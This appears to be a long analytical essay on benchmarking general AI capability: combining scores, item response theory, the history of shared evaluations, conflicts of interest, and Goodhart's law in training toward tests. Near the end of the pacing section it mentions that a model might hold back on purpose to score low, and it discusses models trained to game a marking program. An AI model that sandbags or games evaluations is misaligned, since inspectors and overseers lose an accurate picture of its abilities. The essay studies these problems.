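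His main argument comes from research on people. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, a weak working memory holds back reasoning, and extremely uneven abilities usually go with impairment. But this may not carry over to machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term storage, a profile that would have made school very hard for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI developers work around such gaps. A model that can hold an entire set of documents in its working memory can work for an afternoon without storing anything, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. They expect the first workaround to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. If they are right, strengths only partly compensate for weaknesses, which is a reasonable argument for an average between the arithmetic mean and the minimum.

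The figure of 24 percent is less solid than the idea behind it because it depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's zero for storage would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal zero, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With that floor, the geometric mean is 16 and the combined score is 24. With a floor of one percent, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the combined score about 36.

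Some of the zeros are also rather harsh. GPT-5 got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts because, according to Khoja and Hiscott, it gave invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. That is a bad result, but it doesn't show a total lack of the ability. Whether such a score is 0 or 1 makes little difference to an arithmetic mean but can almost entirely determine a geometric mean.

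The same issue appears within each domain. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning is the sum of five narrower scores, including a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would reduce that 70 percent to 19 percent, or to 5 percent if the five parts counted equally. He concludes that even his 24 percent is probably too generous. But one could split almost any ability finely enough to find a part that a system can't do at all, so organisers who want low scores could get them by using a strict average and splitting abilities into smaller parts.

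The measure also exaggerates progress when an ability's score is near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while its combined score under his formula would rise from 24 to about 55. Perhaps a little lasting memory would be that valuable, but the result follows from the formula and isn't evidence that it would be.

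Fourati's one piece of outside evidence is that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support because the makers of ARC-AGI-2 could have chosen easier puzzles, and GPT-5 would then have scored higher without any change in its abilities.

The choice of average can also reverse the order of real systems. Fourati reproduces results on 17 benchmarks that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. Gemini leads whichever average you use. GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but Claude is ahead on the geometric mean, 42 to 40. The order changes because of one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude scored 36.2 percent. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would be ahead of Claude on both averages.

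### Publishing a profile without a total

One could avoid this argument by not calculating a total. Burnell and colleagues would publish only the cognitive profile. Hendrycks and colleagues publish a total for convenience but recommend always publishing the profile alongside it.

The case for leaving out the total is strong. The profile contains all the information in the total, and readers can apply weights that suit their purpose. Someone choosing a system to transcribe interviews cares about hearing but very little about mathematics. A profile also shows developers what to fix. Without a total, the organisers don't have to defend weights for which there is no evidence.

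A profile often doesn't show which system is better, though. If two systems are equally good overall and their results in ten faculties are unrelated, there is only about one chance in 500 that one of them will lead in all ten. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much weight each faculty gets. People who want a ranking, such as journalists and investors, will probably count the wins or average the scores themselves, and they may do it less carefully than the organisers would have.

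Although the DeepMind plan has no total score, Burnell and colleagues still have to combine the results of many tasks into one score for each faculty, such as memory or attention. They mention simple averaging as the easiest method and a statistical model as a possibly better one. Whatever the method, they want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

### Arrow's theorem

The organisers could try to avoid weights by using only rankings. If planning is marked out of 60 and vision out of 1,000, they can rank the systems in each event without converting the scores to a common scale. Each event then works like a voter ranking the systems as candidates.

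Ranking systems by which of each pair does better on most tests can fail with as few as three systems and three tests. Suppose the systems finish in the order A, B, C on language, B, C, A on planning, and C, A, B on vision. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the comparisons form a cycle and give no overall ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule gets around this entirely. He asked for a rule that produces a proper ranking from any set of results and meets three further demands:

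- If A beats B in every event, A must rank above B overall.
- The order of A and B must depend only on how they did against each other, and not on who else entered.
- No single event may decide the ranking alone, whatever happens in the others.

With three or more systems, no rule based only on rankings can meet all these demands at once.

In practice, organisers usually give up the second one, so the order of two systems can depend on whether a third takes part. For example, a rule might give two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If the order is A, B, C in three events and B, C, A in two, B wins with seven points to A's six, and C comes last with two. If C withdraws, A wins because it beat B in three of the five events.

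Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the actual scores. With an arithmetic mean, for example, C's withdrawal never changes the order of A and B. But the organisers must then compare points in planning with points in vision again. Suppose A leads B by ten points in one event and trails by nine in another, so A wins on the total. If a fifth of the first event's answer key is wrong, A's lead there shrinks to about eight points and B wins on the total, although their order in each event is unchanged.

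In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) tested existing benchmarks for such problems, seven that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each, they calculated how much the order of the models differed from task to task. They then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding weak models or rescaling a task, and measured how far the overall ranking moved. It moved more in benchmarks where the order differed more between tasks.

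If every event puts the systems in the same order, almost any formula for combining the results will reproduce that order. When the events disagree, the totals are close together and small details of the formula decide the winner. Organisers of a multi-event benchmark include very different events on purpose, so they should expect an unstable ranking in which a lead of one or two points means very little. They could recalculate the ranking with several reasonable formulas and announce a winner only if the same system comes first each time.

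Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from differences in how the models were prepared. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same practice material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then matched much more closely. But this procedure measures how good a model could become after practice, so it doesn't remove the disagreement for someone who wants to know what a system can do today.

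### When an event becomes too easy

A formula also has to keep working when the tests change. The best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a version that Epoch AI had since corrected. If this were one of ten tests in an arithmetic mean, that increase alone would have raised the total by about nine points, and further progress on the test could add almost nothing.

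Tests saturate at different times. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 percent, so that test can still separate the leading systems. As more tests saturate, the ranking depends on the few that remain, even if the official weights are equal.

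The organisers will want to replace the saturated events with harder ones. But if they replace an event on which a system scored 98 with one on which it scores 8, the system's mean over ten events drops by nine points even though the system hasn't changed.

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when products disappear from the shops. They can compare the old and new products while both are on sale and join the two price series at that point. The organisers could likewise run both events for a year, calculate the total with each one, and add the difference to later totals. This preserves the trend, but after a few replacements the total can exceed 100 and no longer has a clear meaning as a percentage.

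### Item response theory

Exam boards use a more thorough solution called item response theory. It lets them compare pupils who answered different questions, by estimating the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the pupils. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the ability of the person or system and b is the difficulty of the question, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is one half. The number a describes how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. METR's time horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty.

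In an invented example that applies the formula to whole events, a is 0.2 for both an old event and its harder replacement. System Z scores 88 percent on the old event and 12 percent on the new one. By the formula, Z's ability is 10 points above the old event's difficulty and 10 points below the new event's, so the new event is 20 points harder.

The organisers then retire the old event. A later system, Y, takes only the new one and scores 50 percent, so its ability equals the new event's difficulty, which is 10 points above Z's ability. The formula also predicts that Y would have scored about 98 percent on the old event. Y doesn't have to take it, because Z's results on both events put them on the same scale.

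Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works like this for language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

1. They collect the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks.
2. They assume that each score follows the formula above, with one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.
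3. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.
4. They fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine where the scale starts or how long a point is. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scores aren't percentages and have no upper limit, but you can use the difference between two models' scores to predict how they will compare on a benchmark. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and GPT-5 gets half the questions right, a model 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's scale should get about 97 percent right.

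The index handles saturation better than an average does, but its estimates are still imprecise when a test is saturated. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. For a model that solves about half of them, one more correct answer changes its estimated ability only slightly. Going from 41 to 42 correct changes the estimate nearly eight times as much, and a perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Errors in the answer key also cause problems at high scores, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently able system will get everything right.

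Old values can also shift when new results come in, because Epoch estimates all the values together. One edition of its tables lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.3, and a later one lists it at 142.7. This shift is harmless, but people should compare models using values from the same edition.

The index's most serious limit is that it gives each model a single number for capability. Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a further pattern in Epoch's data that separates models good at carrying out tasks with tools from models good at vision and mathematics. He named the pattern after Claude, a strong example of the first kind. A model of each kind could have the same index, so a buyer who looked only at that number might choose the wrong one.

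The scale also has no mark for human level. The organisers of a multi-event benchmark could add one by giving people the same events and treating each person as another system. But a single number would describe people and machines together even less well than it describes machines alone. An ordinary adult can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but can't solve any of the FrontierMath problems, while a language model can solve some of the problems but can't make the coffee. The formula can't represent this difference, because it assumes that whoever does better on the hard events also does better on the easy ones.

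Burnell and colleagues suggest using it within one ability at a time, where it would work better. Each ability would have its own scale for both people and machines, and the organisers could replace memory tests without changing the results for reasoning. They would still need tests of suitable difficulty. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would show only that its ability lies below the level of the easiest memory test. Somebody would have to write an easier test to find out how far below.

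## Why laboratories might share one assessment

An AI company could write an easier memory test for its own models and never show it to anyone. Adams and colleagues wanted researchers everywhere to build the tests together and compete on them in public. Their case for this has two premises:

1. Reaching human-level AI will take a coordinated effort.
2. To coordinate, researchers need a commonly accepted way to measure small steps toward the goal.

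If both premises are true, the field needs a shared measure. Adams and colleagues state the first premise as a belief and give no evidence for it. They want the measure to be a set of tests because intelligence has many dimensions, some of them still unknown.

### Progress without a plan

Much of the progress since 2016 has come from competing companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training, partly for competitive reasons. Between September and November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3, though the companies had no joint plan to reach that score.

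These companies did build on shared work, though. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They showed that it translated English into German and French better than earlier systems, using test sentences from WMT, an annual shared evaluation. Other researchers knew how hard those sentences were, so they could judge the claim quickly. OpenAI based its first GPT model on the design a year later.

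So the first premise is too strong if "coordinated" means that somebody organises the work. It's more plausible that progress is faster when researchers publish their methods and try them on the same tests.

The second premise is also partly right. Inside one company, developers can track progress with the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls smoothly as they add computing power, even when the model hasn't learned to do anything new that a user would notice. But outsiders rarely see these figures, and they can't directly compare the losses of two models that split text into pieces differently, so people at different organisations need some common measure.

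A shared assessment doesn't have to be official. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the fifth version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a private company. The laboratories didn't have to agree on anything for their models to be compared this way. But Artificial Analysis can change the index whenever it likes, and a score from the fifth version may not be comparable with one from the fourth.

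### Practical reasons for sharing

A shared assessment could be worth having even if AI would reach human level without it, partly because it would make results easier to compare. In the July dispute over ARC-AGI-3, readers had two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's own. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, then said he considers it fair for companies to use general settings that all their customers can use, but not a harness that contains knowledge about the benchmark. He admitted that the comparison might be unequal if companies use different settings, but accepted this as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. Organisers of a shared assessment could settle such rules before anyone has a score to defend.

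Sharing would also save money, mostly on the human baseline. ARC-AGI-2 paid people at least $115 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, testing 1,000 adults on 20 events, with one session per event, would cost $2.3 million in fees alone. If five companies each did this separately, they would spend $11.5 million in total and have five baselines that are hard to compare. If they shared one baseline, each would pay $460,000. Sharing would save less on running the models, because somebody has to test each new model anyway.

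Adams and colleagues put more weight on the division of labour. Some researchers could define events, perhaps with psychologists or philosophers, while others write the generators and marking programs or build systems to compete. Universities could teach courses around these jobs and each specialise in part of the work. Dividing the work matters more now than in 2016, because few universities can afford to train a leading model but many could design a good memory test.

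Governments would get better information too. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Officials can check this number fairly easily, but it's a rough guide to ability, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The Act also allows officials to consider benchmarks, which would be easier if most experts accepted the same set of tests.

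The obvious problem with sharing is free riding. A company could use everyone else's tests to find its weaknesses, copy the methods its rivals publish, and contribute nothing. Something like this happened in the first ARC Prize contest in 2024. The team with the highest score, MindsAI, chose not to publish its method and gave up its claim to a prize. It published its code in 2025, when it came third. The 2026 contest requires entrants to publish their code before they receive an official score on the private puzzles.

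This rule works on teams that want the prize, but a large AI company doesn't need the money. It can have ARC Prize test its models and keep its methods secret, while its engineers read all the published solutions. I-athlon organisers could accept this if the company took the tests in public. They would have more trouble if every company waited for another to pay for the tests, so an entry fee for large companies seems sensible.

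### How the I-athlon platform would work

The platform borrows from existing contests. Its method of producing tests and scoring everyone in the same way is modeled on Graph 500, which ranks supercomputers. Competitors would use the shared server for the tests but could run their systems on their own computers.

Anyone could enter the competition at any time, and good results would qualify a system for head-to-head play-offs at the major AI conferences, much like RoboCup, the football tournament for robots. Adams and colleagues also had students and secondary schools in mind, since contests such as FIRST Robotics had drawn many young people into engineering.

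The I-athlon proposal suggests seeking money from outside sponsors, citing the X-Prize and the DARPA challenges. DARPA's race for driverless vehicles shows how quickly a prize can work. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a desert course of roughly 140 miles, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a course of similar length. An I-athlon prize would be harder to award than one for a race with a visible finish line, because it would depend on the missing formula for the total score.

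An organiser today would also have to decide whether the AI company hands over its model or the organiser hands over the questions. A company won't want to upload its best model to someone else's server, where the files could be copied. The organiser won't want to send secret questions to the company. Sending them is less of a problem if a generator produces the questions, because the organiser can use a new seed for every session.

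ARC Prize, which uses fixed sets of secret puzzles, runs separate competitions for different kinds of AI system. On Kaggle, a website for data science contests, teams submit complete programs that run without internet access, so the programs can't depend on GPT or Claude. ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet, on different secret puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) lists a best Kaggle result of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle, and 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20. The two results come from different puzzles and very different budgets, so even a single organiser can't always compare all systems on one scale.

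### Shared evaluations in speech, search and vision

AI researchers have shared tests since the 1980s, so there is some evidence about whether it helps.

The oldest case is speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs complained in a letter that people in the field built impressive demonstrations and learned little from them. DARPA funded a speech programme in the 1970s but let it end. When the agency returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne insisted that all the funded teams work on the same tasks and let a neutral body, the American standards agency now called NIST, score their results.

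The teams shared recordings with transcripts for training, and a scoring method. NIST kept other recordings for the tests. The main measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person said. If someone says "show me the two ships in port" and the system writes "show me two chips in port", it has left out one of the seven words and got another wrong, so the error rate is 2/7, or 29 percent.

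The early speech recognition tasks used questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tasks used newspaper text and then telephone conversations between strangers. IBM's error rate on these conversations fell from 43 percent in 1995 to about 15 percent in 2004. In 2016 Microsoft's system reached 5.9 percent, the same as the professional transcribers in its comparison. IBM soon measured other transcribers at 5.1 percent, so it was unclear whether Microsoft's system had matched human accuracy.

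Sharing probably caused some of this improvement, although computers were also getting faster and the winning method of the 1980s and 1990s, the hidden Markov model, dates from before the shared tests. Everyone could see from the scores that this statistical method was better than handwritten rules, and the teams had to explain their systems at a workshop after each round. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho (2017) credits much of the success of machine learning to this arrangement of common data, many competitors and a neutral referee.

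NIST started another shared evaluation in 1992, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), for programs that search large collections of documents. Scoring a search requires knowing which documents are relevant, and the first collection contained about 740,000 documents. NIST asked each team for a ranked list of results, combined the top 100 from every list, and had people read only those. With 25 teams, that meant at most 2,500 documents for each search. No team could have done this alone, because a single system's list would miss many relevant documents that the others found.

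Researchers at Cornell University kept the old versions of their search program and ran every version on each year's tests. The program became about twice as effective in TREC's first several years. This is better evidence of improvement than rising scores in an annual contest, where the tests might have become easier.

TREC is also the only one of these evaluations with a well-known study of its economic effects. RTI International, a research institute, estimated for NIST in 2010 that each dollar spent on TREC had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for researchers. It credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which it said had saved American users up to about 3 billion hours. The figure of a third seems uncertain, because the study relied heavily on surveys and interviews, many of them with TREC participants, and because search companies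 were also learning from billions of clicks that they didn't share.

Shared tests also didn't ensure that TREC's researchers kept making progress. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of published results on TREC's collections and found no upward trend since 1998. Many papers had reported progress by comparing a new method with a weak old one, although better results on the same tests were already public.

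The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs built by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, teams trained systems on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then used them to label new ones whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A system could make five guesses for each photograph. The best error rate was 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate to 15 percent, while the next-best team was at 26. By 2017 the best error rate was little more than 2 percent.

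Neural networks of this kind had existed since the 1980s, and a similar one won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. Someone would probably have shown their value without ImageNet, though perhaps a few years later. But the ImageNet contest produced a result that people who disliked neural networks couldn't easily dismiss, and most of the field switched to them within about two years. ImageNet's photographs were just as important, because the network needed a great many labelled examples to learn from. A benchmark that shares only a secret test wouldn't provide those examples.

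These three cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the shared evaluations that went well. Economists are unlikely to study the effects of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which attracted four systems in 2016. The successful evaluations had shared training data as well as a common test, and the participants usually explained how their systems worked. Adams and colleagues didn't require competitors to publish their methods, which may have been a mistake.

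### The Kaggle hackathon

In March 2026 Google DeepMind asked the public to help build the tests for its list of ten cognitive faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 hackathon on Kaggle, which Google owns. It covered the five faculties for which they thought good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The best two entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the best four overall would win $25,000 each. Entrants had a month and could try their tests on leading models through Kaggle.

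One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test by two researchers at Eros Innovation, an entertainment and AI company. According to the company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE measures whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and act on it, for instance by declining to answer. The researchers tested eight models on questions about mathematics, logic and facts.

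Asking a model how confident it is doesn't settle this, because it might say "60 percent" and then behave as if it were certain. One of the other entrants tried to get around the problem with bets, as explained by zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $30, and declining to answer pays nothing. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering pays on average

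10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is positive only if p is above 75 percent. A model that reports 60 percent confidence and still answers is either misreporting its confidence or failing to use it. The method assumes that the model answers in whatever way maximizes its expected winnings, regardless of risk.

zxsimon and a partner won a smaller prize with a different entry, Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions. In one game the player can gather gold directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces it. The goal changes halfway through, so a good player has to notice and switch plans. A small Claude model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and then it carried on building.

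Turn Bench shows what two people with a good idea can contribute, but it is still far from a finished event. Only five people tested the games, while DeepMind's plan calls for a large, representative sample of adults. The games were also expensive to run because there are eight versions with 100 scenarios each, and the models wrote long explanations on every turn. Kaggle had to increase the computing budget. zxsimon concedes that there is no evidence yet that models that do well in the games will also do well at real work.

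Rojas reports that in November DeepMind added a second hackathon for Humanity's First Exam, lasting three weeks and with $50,000 in prizes. DeepMind's cognitive profile will need much more than this, because somebody still has to turn the winning tests into events that each measure one faculty, keep part of them secret, and pay for the human baseline.

### ARC Prize and the other organisers

ARC Prize is a more established programme. Its foundation has run a contest every year since 2024, and the 2025 round attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers. Donors and sponsors provide the money, and the prizes for 2026 total $2 million. The foundation also tests commercial models itself. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all included ARC-AGI results in the documents they publish with new models.

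The ARC Prize contest offers unusually clear evidence that sharing methods helps, because you can trace who borrowed what. The ARChitects won in 2024 and published their code. NVARC, the 2025 winner, combined an improved version of their approach with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that won that year's best paper prize. In 2026, the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to a program called The Duck, which resembles an earlier harness from Duke University, according to ARC Prize (2026).

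MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include most large chip companies, began by comparing how fast computers can train and run AI models. Companies measure their own machines under common rules, and the other entrants review the results before publication. Competitors make good reviewers because each has an interest in finding the others' mistakes. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, which sends chatbots thousands of hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades the answers.

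In November 2024, government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union formed a network to cooperate on testing. In their first joint exercise, they tested an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change its result. Later exercises covered answers in about ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents. Taxpayers fund this work, so the institutes depend less on AI companies for money. But they still need the companies' permission to test a model before its release, and they focus mostly on safety rather than general intelligence.

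Laboratories can cooperate most easily by sharing formats. The reporting standard STREAM sets out a common way for developers to describe their human comparisons, and the British institute publishes Inspect, free software for writing and running tests. If two laboratories use the same format, a reader can at least see why their results differ.

None of these organisations runs a whole multi-event benchmark with a human baseline, but together they have most of the necessary parts, including prize money, secret tests, rules for review and a way to involve governments.

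### The dispute over FrontierMath

A shared test must also be trustworthy, and a dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how a test's organiser can lose trust. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems that professional mathematicians had written for it. The best models at the time could solve about 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent.

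Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known who they were working for, because Epoch's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the people who wrote the problems.

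In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and the two tests used different selections of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Even an honest company has an advantage if it can access the problems. Its engineers can see which kinds of problem their model fails on and work on those, which its rivals can't do. An outsider who sees a high score can't tell how much of it came from this advantage. Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by naming its funder at the beginning, giving the funder no access to the problems, and running the first tests itself.

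The same concern applies, more mildly, to other organisers. DeepMind pays for its hackathons, belongs to the company that owns Kaggle, and makes some of the models that people will test. Chollet has said that ARC Prize discussed at length with OpenAI how best to test its models. Organisers need such advice because OpenAI knows its own software best, but OpenAI also wants a high score. If several competing companies paid into a common fund, none could control the tests alone, though they might still prefer tests that suit them all.

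### Whether one target narrows research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that people who use the word "AGI" seem to agree on a goal when they mean different things by it. They also argue that researchers can adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck, with little discussion of whether it is the right one. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

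A well-funded benchmark can attract people to work on it. In its report on the first contest, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and had heard from large laboratories that had started internal projects. The startups may have learned something useful, but they presumably set aside other work. A year later the foundation described its role as being the best possible "North Star" towards AGI, a metaphor that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise.

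Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) made an early version of this argument about speech recognition in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. They complained that new ideas usually perform worse at first than polished old ones, so researchers who have to show a lower error rate every year will avoid them. All three had worked on neural networks for speech, which became the dominant approach in the field about 15 years later.

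ImageNet is evidence on the other side. Neural networks were unpopular in computer vision before 2012, and a shared test let a small group prove the majority wrong. Perhaps the difference is that speech teams depended on DARPA's money and had a lot to lose from a bad year, while anyone could enter ImageNet with an odd idea and lose only time. The I-athlon would also be open to anyone, so it would be closer to ImageNet as long as funding agencies didn't tie grants to the total score.

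Having 20 events also helps, since a team with a new approach to memory can try for the best score in the memory event alone. But this doesn't answer the main objection of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. A program that detects crop disease or helps a deaf person follow a conversation could be very valuable without resembling human intelligence, and it would score close to zero in all 20 events. Funders would have to remember that the benchmark measures only one kind of progress.

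### Speeding up a risky race

People who worry about the dangers of AGI might consider a successful shared benchmark harmful because it could speed up the development of AGI. One official goal of the 2026 ARC Prize is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI", and Adams and colleagues also wanted to motivate faster progress. The historical evidence for shared evaluations supports this objection. If TREC really produced a third of the improvement in web search, a successful I-athlon could bring forward systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

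A shared test would probably encourage racing less today than it would have in 2016, because the large companies already have strong commercial reasons to race and would compare their models on other tests if this one didn't exist. A new public ranking could still add some pressure. For example, a company in second place might release a model before finishing its safety checks.

People who want to slow AI development also need measurements. In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for deliberate pacing of AI development. Suppose the companies agreed to let the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rise by no more than 10 points a year, compared with about 14 now. (No such agreement exists.) Somebody would have to test every company's newest models in the same way, including unreleased ones, or no company would know whether the others were complying.

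Unlike a contest, a benchmark for pacing wouldn't need prizes, play-offs or published solutions. The organisers could report the results to governments or inspectors without a public ranking. They would need more tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, but could leave out events like imagination.

A pacing agreement would also change the companies' incentives. In a contest, each company tries to get the best out of its model, but a company close to the agreement's limit would want a low score. It could easily get one by using a careless prompt or giving the model too little time to reason. The model might also hold back on purpose. zxsimon worried about this when leading models did badly in early versions of Turn Bench, and concluded that a score depends on both a model's ability and how well the test elicits that ability. Inspectors would therefore need enough access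 and computing power to look for the model's best performance themselves.

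## Training toward the test

Without a pacing agreement, every company wants a high score, and training for the test may be the cheapest way to get one. Suppose a company could raise its model's score on a memory test by ten points either by spending $20 million to improve the model's memory or by spending $1 million to have it practise that kind of test (the figures are invented). If only a few researchers follow the results, the company may do neither. Once customers, investors and governments follow them, ten points are easily worth $1 million, and the model will score higher on the test but forget as much as before in other tasks.

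The main objection to a shared multi-event benchmark is that as more people accept it, developers gain more from training for it, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of ability. Acceptance also increases the reward for real improvement, so the force of the objection depends on how much easier it is to practice for the tests than to develop the ability they are meant to measure.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

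The objection is an application of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four different problems that the law covers, and each can happen to a benchmark.

**Regressional.** A score reflects both ability and luck, so anyone who picks the highest scorers also picks the lucky ones. Suppose systems' true abilities typically differ from the average by 10 points, chance typically moves a score by 5, and both follow a bell curve. Ability then accounts for 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80 percent, of a system's lead on average, so a system that scores 20 points above the average is probably only about 16 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, points out that it also seems the easiest to correct, because you can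 shrink the lead by the same arithmetic.

In the extremal case, the score reaches a range where it no longer measures what it did at lower scores. FutureHouse judged about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam to be incorrect or misleading. Up to about 70 percent, a higher score on those questions mostly reflects more knowledge. A model that scores 90 percent has probably matched many of the mistakes, so its score may be worse evidence of knowledge than a score of 70 percent.

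**Causal.** Somebody raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example. Well-informed answers tend to be long, so a marking program may learn to give long answers more points. A developer can then raise a model's score by training it to write longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who raises pupils' marks in two different tests at once by training them in test-taking.

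In the **adversarial** case, the people under test have goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The builders of Eugene Goostman wanted to win a Turing test contest, so they gave their program a character that excused bad answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. This suggests that organisers needn't worry much about an event in which tricks are worth two or three points, but should worry about one in which a single trick earns full marks, because the teams that found it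 may fill the top of the ranking.

### Contamination and training on the test task

A company can train toward a test with or without seeing its items. In the I-athlon's event with shuffled film frames, a contaminated model is one whose training data included the same films in the right order. This can easily happen by accident, since developers collect text and pictures from much of the web and many benchmarks are public.

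A developer can also leave the test films out of training, cut up 100,000 other films, and train the model to reassemble those. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. The term covers any practice in which developers use their knowledge of a test to decide how to train, and they list several examples from published reports. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions and answers to the model's early training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by checking which ones led to good benchmark results.

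Developers can automate the choice of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that uses a small program to predict which documents most resemble the questions in a set of benchmarks. By default, the method keeps only the best-matching tenth of the text.

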